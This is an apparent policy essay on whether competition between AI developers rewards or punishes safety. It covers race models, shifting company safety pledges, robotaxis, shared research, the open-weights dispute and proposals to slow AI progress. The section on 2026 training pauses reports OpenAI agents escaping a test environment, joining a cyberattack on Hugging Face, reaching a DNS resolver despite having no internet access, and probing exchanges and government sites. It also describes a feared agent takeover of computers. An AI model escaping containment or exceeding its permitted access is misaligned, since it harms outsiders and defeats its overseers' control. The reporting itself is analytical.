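Developer A earns more by being careless whether developer B is careful (60 instead of 50) or careless (30 instead of 0). The same is true of B, so both are careless and each earns 30. Each would earn 50 if both were careful, so safety conflicts with profit only when the developers choose separately.

This outcome assumes that the first developer to finish takes everything and that a developer who causes an accident loses only the profit from that one product. Changing these assumptions can make care the better choice, so whether the outcome applies to AI depends largely on how well they describe it.

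### Why more rivals and more knowledge can raise the danger

The best-known model of an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams try to be first to build a very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
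4. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e stands for enmity, so a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Take n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But its own success also becomes less likely by ε, which matters only if it would have won anyway, and that happens 1/n of the time. The gain and the loss balance when

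s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. Extra teams lower safety because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from making its own AI dangerous.

Now let every team know every capability. The most capable team always wins, but its safety level can be no higher than its lead over the second team divided by e. If it were more cautious than that, the second team would find it worthwhile to drop its own precautions and overtake. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winner therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster. For μ = 2 and e = 1, the model's formulas give these overall chances of disaster:

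| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Knowledge makes the most difference when there are only two teams. Halving the hostility between teams (e) cuts the risk for five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%.

Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. If capability matters a lot (μ = 4) and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. More information can also make teams safer. When μ and e are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

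The model omits courts, customers who might leave and the possibility of a second attempt. It assumes that being first is worth a great deal, so it can't be evidence that this is true of AI. Its result about knowledge concerns knowledge of capability, not of precautions, so it doesn't count against disclosure laws such as California's SB 53.

### When enforcing safety goes too far

A careless race also finishes sooner, which may be good for society. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, include this benefit. In their model a careless developer works v times as fast as a careful one, but has a chance r of a disaster that costs it everything. When the final prize is large enough to outweigh earlier income and the cost of precautions, the payoffs, as shares of the prize per unit of time, are roughly:

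- ½ each if both developers are careful
- (1 − r)v / 2 each if both are careless
- (1 − r)v for a careless developer and nothing for a careful one, if they meet.

Two careful developers do better than two careless ones if r is above 1 − 1/v. But developers in the model copy whoever is doing well, and care spreads only if it earns more in total against the two kinds of opponent:

½ + 0 > (1 − r)v + (1 − r)v / 2, which means r > 1 − 1/(3v).

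If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%.

| Risk of disaster | Better for developers as a group | What competition produces |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Carelessness |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Carelessness |
| Above 78% | Care | Care |

Safety needs enforcement only in the middle row. At a risk of 20%, two careless developers expect 0.6 each, compared with 0.5 for two careful ones, so punishing carelessness would reduce the total. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. To avoid it, a regulator would have to know both r and v, which nobody knows early in a technology's life.

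*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by the same group, compared punishments with rewards. It found that strong enough punishment makes careful development prevail throughout the middle range, but can hold back innovation when the risk is low. Rewards that speed up careful developers, such as shared staff or knowledge, avoided that problem in several scenarios. The 2021 paper proposes a voluntary pledge. Developers who don't sign can take risks openly, and only those who sign and then break the pledge face a penalty.

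The biggest weakness of these models is that they assume a disaster wipes out the careless developer's winnings and harms nobody else. "Better for the group" therefore means better for developers. If an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon, the harm to outsiders could make caution the right choice for society even when the risk is far below 33%. The low-risk row fits products whose failures mostly hurt the companies that make them.

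### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies rarely admit to cutting safety because of competition, but they now state in their policies when they might. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to "adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Max Tegmark, president of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, criticized the clause, according to Fortune (2025).

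The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that some testers were getting only days, whereas one GPT-4 tester had six months. Shorter testing is not necessarily worse, though the change looks like the result of a race. OpenAI said it had built automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases and still did slower expert reviews. Outsiders can't tell how much the lost testing time had contributed to safety without knowing how many dangerous behaviours each method catches.

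Anthropic's case is clearer because the company gave up a promise and explained why. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

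The new policy's appendix makes delay depend on what rivals do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
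| One rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first promise closely resembles the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader can only be as safe as its lead allows. The policy says Anthropic would also strongly consider pausing in other situations, but doesn't commit it to pausing.

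This is good evidence that expected competition weakens promises, but weaker evidence that it has made models more dangerous. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It also gave other reasons in the post announcing the change (Anthropic, 2026): tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had turned towards competitiveness, and one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. The company kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which had been affordable.

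The same post also describes competition encouraging safety. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". But they copied the promise when it demanded little of them, and two of the three companies later made theirs depend on what rivals do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought it more honest to drop the commitments openly than to break them silently later. A promise that a company can rewrite is much weaker than the pledges in Han and colleagues' model, which carry a penalty.

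### When accidents cost more than care

In the first payoff table, an accident only destroyed the careless developer's profit. Suppose it also costs that developer $50 million in fines and lost business, and that its customers move to the rival if the rival has had no accident. All the other numbers stay the same.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50, 50 | 40, 40 |
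| A is careless | 40, 40 | 22, 22 |

Care is now the better choice whatever the other developer does, and with these numbers this result requires both changes. If customers moved but there was no further cost, carelessness would still be the better choice. If there was a further cost but customers did not move, two careful developers would stay careful, but two careless ones would not change.

The robotaxi market nearly fits this second table. In August 2023 California allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to sell driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. General Motors owned most of Cruise, and Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. On 2 October a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres.

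California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. It later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

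Waymo kept growing, reporting more than 400,000 paid rides a week in February 2026, up from 250,000 in April 2025. It calculated that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo made that comparison itself, but outsiders can check it because it uses crash reports that companies must file with the government. The distance is still too short to show whether Waymo prevents deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only one or two over 127 million miles.

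Two companies are a small sample, and they differed in more than safety. Waymo had started earlier and had a richer owner, and General Motors cited the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market. Waymo also had safety failures. It recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and the next month one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Federal regulators investigated both problems, but Waymo stayed in business. One crash therefore does not have to end a company, and Cruise's handling of the investigation probably hurt it as much as the crash did.

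The woman Cruise injured was a pedestrian, not a customer, and passengers might have kept riding if the state had not withdrawn the company's permits. The withdrawal made the injury expensive for Cruise. Competition then rewarded Waymo, but only because a regulator had the power to take its rival off the road.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of a capability from its spread through the economy. It argues that safety concerns limit how fast AI spreads in fields where mistakes are serious. Hospitals, banks and transport authorities want evidence that a system works before they rely on it, so safety work can help AI spread.

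One of their own examples shows how slowly this check can work. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. By the time outside researchers tested it at a Michigan hospital and found that it missed about two-thirds of cases, hundreds of hospitals were using it. Buyers reward safety only if they can tell how safe a product is. General chatbots faced even less of a check, since hundreds of millions of people began using them without any institution having to approve them.

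### The training pauses of 2026

Slow adoption also doesn't protect against accidents that happen before a developer has sold anything, because customers can't prevent them by choosing a safer product. In July 2026 thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and stopped it.

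OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company isolated its test environments more strictly from the internet and from one another, and began to monitor all training and testing in which its stronger models used tools. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered, close to the overhead of Anthropic's first filters. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

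OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). It had another reason to slow down. On 7 August it had announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in an unreleased model, Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Its own framework required stronger safeguards during the development of a model at that level. So a voluntary promise constrained a leading company during intense competition.

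On 20 September, despite the new safeguards, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached a DNS resolver, the service that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. It resumed in October, after barring internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

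These pauses show that a visible failure can outweigh the fear of falling behind, at least for a few weeks. They did little harm compared with what happened to Cruise, since OpenAI kept its existing products on sale and released GPT-6 Astra that September. Frontier training requires no permit, so there was none to withdraw. The pauses came after agents had harmed outsiders, and the second escape happened about a month after OpenAI had announced its improvements. A company that expects rivals to keep going has a reason to restart as soon as its safeguards seem adequate, and OpenAI misjudged its safeguards at least once.

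Transluce, an independent research firm, helped to reveal the problem when it found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, according to Kahn. OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some involving government websites in the United States and Australia. The company would have had less reason to stop if outsiders had not detected the problem.

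### The race between states

Governments may also give up safety to stay ahead of one another. After OpenAI's second training pause, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because "we're leading China by a lot", as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if a lead lasts, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than lightly governed AI removes.

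On the first point, he cites Stanford's AI Index. In a ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and received $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Open publication, people changing jobs and cheaper training all helped rivals catch up.

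The figures support the claim that leads can be short, but some make leads look shorter than they are. Two models that get nearly everything right on an old test will have similar scores even if one is much better at harder work. The data also end in February 2025, before models could do much of what now worries security agencies.

Abiri's case that rules cause little delay is weaker. He points out that Britain's financial regulator cut the time to authorise new products by 40% for firms in its "sandbox", a supervised scheme for testing them. He adds that the median American drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. These examples show that a well-run regulator causes less delay than a slow one, but they don't show that its rules cause none. As evidence that China regulates AI too, he cites a security assessment that held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for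 about six months, but this is also an example of a rule slowing a developer down.

The value of a short lead depends on what a country can do with it. Abiri thinks a country that races takes on permanent risks for a temporary benefit, because its adversaries get the same dangerous capabilities months later. He cites an opposing view from analysts at the Center for a New American Security, who consider it critical that the United States develop breakthrough capabilities first. Their view is persuasive in cybersecurity. If a model can find weaknesses in important software, a country that has it six months early can repair its own systems before others can attack them. OpenAI makes a similar argument for giving defenders such models first.

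That benefit disappears if someone steals the model. Rules that require developers to protect their weights from theft therefore help preserve a lead, while a long review before release may shorten it. A government that wants to stay ahead has a reason to adopt the security rules even if it rejects the review, so "regulation" is too broad a category for either side's argument.

Abiri's evidence of a close race is also worrying, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model a small lead makes the leader cut safety. A government may take risks because its lead is small, even if that is a poor reason to take them.

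### Which effect wins

Three conditions largely decide whether competition rewards or punishes safety, and the two-developer example shows how much each can matter.

Whether competition rewards safety depends partly on whether people can see the harm. In the second table, a careless developer facing a careful one expected $40 million. If only a quarter of accidents come to light, and the developer keeps its profit after accidents that stay hidden, its chance of losing that profit falls from 40% to 10%. Its expected return rises to 0.9 × $100 million − 0.1 × $50 million = $85 million, and being careful is no longer the more profitable choice.

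Whether competition punishes an accident depends partly on who is harmed. Customers can leave, but outsiders need a court or a regulator to hold the developer responsible. If accidents hurt only outsiders and nobody makes the developer pay, a careless developer that beats a careful one keeps the full $100 million it won.

**How much the winner takes.** The results in the first table, where accidents bring no extra penalty, change if the careless developer wins only $60 million of the market by finishing first. Allowing for accidents, it can then expect $36 million, less than the $50 million it would earn by being careful. Its careful rival keeps $40 million, more than the $30 million it would expect if it became careless too. Both developers therefore do better by being careful, even without regulation.

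Real cases combine the conditions in different ways. The last column of this table is a judgment, not a measurement.

| Case | Visible harm? | Who suffers? | Gain from being first | Likely effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | Yes, quickly | Passengers and other road users | Modest, since companies expand city by city | Rewards safety if regulators can withdraw permits |
| Unreliable business software | Often | Mostly customers | Modest | Rewards safety |
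| Agents that escape during testing | Only if someone detects them | Outsiders | Possibly large | Mixed |
| Models that could help make biological weapons | Perhaps not until an attack | Outsiders | Possibly large | Punishes safety |

Governments can change the first two conditions by requiring incident reports and making developers pay for the harm they cause. The third is harder to change, and nobody yet knows how much the winner of the AI race would take. If AI systems begin to do most of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. Developers who expect this have a strong reason to race, even if they are wrong.

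## What shared research and open models add to progress

Companies can compete over some of their work and share the rest. Nelson cited open science as a reason to reject the choice between competition and collaboration. One of her examples, protein folding, is a good one, though the decisive advance came from a private laboratory.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into affects what it does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. The Protein Data Bank, a free public archive, opened in 1971 with seven of these shapes and held nearly 200,000 by 2022, according to *Protein Data Bank*. *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)* reports that at least 60,000 scientists have contributed to it.

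Every two years, research teams compete in CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes from amino acid sequences alone. The organisers use shapes that experimenters have recently solved but not yet made public, so nobody can look up the answers. AlphaFold, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had the lowest median error of the 146 entries in 2020. Its error was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*).

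DeepMind's engineers redesigned their system for that contest but trained it on the public archive. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* argues that AlphaFold would have been impossible without the archive's structures, and cites an estimate that reproducing them would cost about $19 billion. DeepMind's predictions then became a shared resource too, in a free database that grew from 300,000 structures in 2021 to more than 214 million and has over two million users, according to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*.

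Rival groups working on protein structure prediction shared the data, which was expensive to produce and cheap to copy, and competed over methods. This case can't show how much later AlphaFold would have come if the Protein Data Bank had charged for access, because there was no second archive to compare it with.

### Genes and telephone patents

The human genome offers a better test, because two groups sequenced it under different rules. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and later required its laboratories to post their data online within 24 hours. Celera, a private firm, began sequencing in 1999 and published a draft in 2001. It charged drug companies $5–15 million a year for its data. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research, but commercial users had to negotiate a licence. These terms lapsed for each gene once the public project had sequenced it too, which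 everyone expected to happen by 2003.

Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, traced what happened to the 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, that spent time under Celera's terms. She used three comparisons:

1. Celera's genes against other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009, Celera's had an average of 1.2 scientific publications and the others 2.1. Companies and hospitals offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. But the public project had given priority to genes with known medical value, so Celera's may have been less promising from the start. Adjusting for earlier publications reduced the gaps to 20–30%.
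2. Each gene against itself. Publications rose in the first year after Celera's terms lapsed and stayed higher.
3. Celera genes released in 2002 against those released in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which genes came first, so the timing was close to random. Scientists' knowledge of the later group stayed roughly a year behind.

The third comparison is the most convincing because it is closest to an experiment. Together, the comparisons are strong evidence that even a short restriction slowed later research.

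Williams's results don't show that Celera slowed genetics overall, and she doesn't claim that they do. A 25% loss on 6% of genes comes to about 1.5% of all the research she counted. After Celera announced its plans in 1998, the public project moved its target from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited competition from Celera. If research proceeds at a steady rate, getting every gene two months sooner would have made up for a 1.5% loss over nine years. Competition to sequence the genome may therefore have sped up progress while the restrictions on using the results slowed it. Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment to Celera in exchange for free access might have served the public better.

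Governments can also force a company to share. In 1956 the Bell System, America's dominant telephone company, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge and to stay out of other industries. The 7,820 patents covered inventions from Bell Labs, including the transistor. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured later inventions by how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. The settlement increased these citations by 17% in the first five years. The increase was 32% for start-ups and individual inventors, and about 6% for large, old companies.

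Telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about, had no increase. Bell's local telephone companies kept buying their equipment from Bell's own factories, so a rival could use the patents but had almost nobody to sell to. The final version of the study (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other owners and again found a lasting gain only outside telecommunications.

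Bell itself built less on its old patents afterwards, but the drop was too small to cancel the gain. Its profits were regulated, which probably limited its reaction. A company that funds research with profits from exclusive use of the results might cut back much more if it expected to have to give those results away. The benefit of access also varies. Watzinger and colleagues cite one study in which later innovation rose by 50% after courts struck down patents, and another that found no effect from gene patents.

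### What open weights add and remove

An open-weight release usually shares less than the Protein Data Bank did, because most developers keep their training data and code private. But outsiders can still examine the model's internals, retrain it and check its developer's claims. The studies of the safety tax on reasoning models depended on this access, since Huang and colleagues needed a model's weights to retrain it.

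*Position* (2025) argues that frontier developers should be required to release small versions of their models. It counts more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used descendants of LLaMA, which Meta first released in 2023. Developers of closed models later adopted several of the resulting tools. The count doesn't show how many of these studies would have happened without LLaMA. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) warns that LLaMA's effect is hard to isolate, because research on language models was already very active and there is no direct record of which researchers used LLaMA.

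Open weights also put pressure on prices, because any company with enough chips can sell access to the same model. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that open models had about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run, according to MIT Sloan. But closed models handled nearly 80% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. In a later snapshot, reported by Tunguz in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, open models' share was 69.1%. That figure probably overstates their share of the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily.

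The supply of open models is not guaranteed. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to a model's owner. Owners who publish weights must therefore expect a longer-term advantage, and they could stop if that expectation changed.

The risks of publishing weights come from losing control of the model, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. After a release, the developer can't see who is using the model or stop them from training away its safeguards. Even retraining for harmless purposes can weaken those safeguards by accident. If the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Release can't be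 undone, whereas a developer can still open a closed model later. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses judging a release by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. This makes a release easier to justify when people can already download a similar model. But small increases add up. If each new release raised the chance of an attack by 5% of its previous level, ten releases would raise it by 63%.

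Open models have consistently trailed the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Governments therefore usually have some months to learn what a closed model can do before anyone can download an equally capable one.

### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. A White House official also accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, meaning that it was trained on the outputs of another model, Anthropic's Fable 5 (The Next Web, *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, 2026).

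That response was Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories at first, including Nvidia and Meta, and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*. Google and OpenAI signed within days, leaving Anthropic the only frontier developer that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

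The letter argues that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models, keep a few providers from controlling the market, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. It concedes that modified versions of open models are "difficult to trace or reverse" but warns that closed models can also fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". This warning is reasonable, since OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face the same month.

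The letter also compares open weights with open-source software, which became more secure because many people could find and fix its faults. The comparison is weaker for misuse. People who run flawed software have a reason to install a fix because it protects them, but someone who wants an AI model to help with an attack would want to keep the unsafe version.

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he thinks public weights are irrelevant to that danger. His second is that models will be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will be badly aligned. He thinks open weights may increase these risks, but that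 barring American businesses from using them would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei asked for three other measures: keeping powerful chips from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) replied that distillation is a way of learning, not theft, and that restricting open models would leave the world building on non-American ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, called the testing plan "a DMV for AI" (the DMV issues driving licences in the US) and predicted that it would cause long queues and handicap the US against China (Fortune, 2026).

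Both sides have commercial interests, so those interests don't show which side is right. Nvidia sells more chips if open models spread, while Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from weaker Chinese competition.

The two documents are closer than the quarrel suggests, since both oppose a ban and want targeted rules for improper distillation. They differ more over testing. If two models, one closed and one open, are equally able to help someone make a biological weapon, the closed one might pass a safety test because filters block dangerous requests, while the open one would fail because users can remove its safeguards. The test would then effectively ban open models above a certain level of capability. Amodei says new training methods may make open models safer, which would ease this problem, but the letter's signatories have reason to worry about it.

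They also disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and the answer may differ by field. If a model finds a software fault, a company can repair it in days. Amodei points out that a defence against a new virus could take years to deliver, even if a model helped someone create the virus quickly. He wants tests before release to answer such questions, but tests can only show what a model can do, not how fast hospitals or software companies would respond.

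Mandatory tests would also need to work across borders. Amodei accepts that China would have to take part, but Sacks assumes it would not do so. Z.AI's framework shows that at least one Chinese developer accepts the need for stricter limits on open releases, though the framework is voluntary rather than legally binding.

The American government has so far avoided a ban. In August the White House gave companies a voluntary plan for testing closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. The plan left out American open-weight models, at least at first, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Nobody can recall those models if a problem appears later. By November officials were considering a rule that companies disclose their use of Chinese models, as Airbnb would have to do for its customer service agent (ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms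 to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026)). Such a rule might reduce American dependence on them, but it would do little about misuse, for the reason Amodei gave against a ban.

### Between secrecy and open release

A month before the letter, Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, had argued that the AI community was dividing between two bad outcomes. In one, powerful open models spread without adequate safety oversight. In the other, a few companies control the technology. They consider both fears legitimate and propose a third path, in three steps:

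1. Regulators need expert advice, but nearly everyone who understands frontier models works for the companies that build them.
2. Universities lack the resources to train independent experts. New non-profit institutions should therefore do research at the frontier, with permanent support from governments, industry and philanthropists.
3. These institutions could spread knowledge without publishing weights. For example, trusted researchers could examine a model's internals under rules that its developer could not change at will.

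Their precedents are patents, which give inventors temporary protection in return for publishing how an invention works, and medicine, where people outside the company help judge a new drug. They say one blog post can't prescribe the exact design.

They are right that other options exist. Celera's terms already lay between secrecy and free release, and so does the proposal for small open models. But later research still fell under Celera's terms, even though academics could use the data free, so a middle option can lose some of the benefits of openness. The options also protect different things:

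| Option | Can outsiders study the internals? | Can start-ups build on it freely? | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the full model's weights | Yes | Yes, if the licence allows | No |
| Publish a smaller version | Yes, but only of the smaller model | Yes, with less capability | No, but it can do less harm |
| Give trusted researchers access | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sell access to a closed model | Very little | Only on the developer's terms | Yes |

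Giving trusted researchers access to frontier models would spread knowledge about them and so weaken the companies' influence over policy advice. It would reduce the companies' market power much less, because a start-up would still have to buy access from a frontier developer, just as makers of telephone equipment still depended on Bell to buy their products after they could use its patents. Asawa and Gonzalez want the new institutions to advance AI capabilities too. That might eventually create a rival to the companies, but the institutions would then have to decide whether to publish their own models' weights.

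Funding is another difficulty, since Asawa and Gonzalez acknowledge that frontier developers once had similar public aims and adopted for-profit structures because research became so expensive. They hope permanent outside funding would prevent a repeat, although money from industry could bring back the conflicts of interest they want to remove. They refute the claim that only two outcomes are possible. To show that a third would give the public more safety and less concentrated power, they would need to specify who runs the institutions, which models their researchers can examine, and who pays when a frontier training run costs more than a university's whole research budget.

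## When rival developers agree to slow down

Developers usually share research to move faster, but in September 2026 the heads of several rival companies said the industry should slow down together. They called this pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Pacing gives up some capability gains for safety. It may also require competitors to cooperate in ways that competition law forbids, so it tests two of Nelson's three pairs.

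Staff raised the idea before their chief executives did. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing it, though they did not ask for a slowdown. They turned to the government because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

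### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. His second was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

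A slowdown helps only if developers can use the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers had little to study. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, and he believes that another year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

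His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei expected some of this to need government support for legal reasons.
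3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that each side can verify what the other does.

Rivals responded within hours. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, also backed the call (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had joined them by that night, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if training slowed.

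### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead over China, so if China doesn't take part, democracies can delay by no more than the length of their lead. Suppose American developers at full speed would reach a dangerous level of capability in 18 months, and Chinese developers in 27. At two-thirds speed, the Americans would also take 27 months. They would gain nine months for safety work but have no lead left at the end.

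The size of America's lead over China is uncertain. Open models, the best of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that gap reflects China's position, American developers who slowed down alone would have at most a year before China caught up, which is the low end of what Amodei hopes for. But this assumes that Chinese developers would work at the same speed whatever the Americans did. If they learn partly from American models, as a White House official alleged Moonshot did, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the Americans would keep more of their lead.

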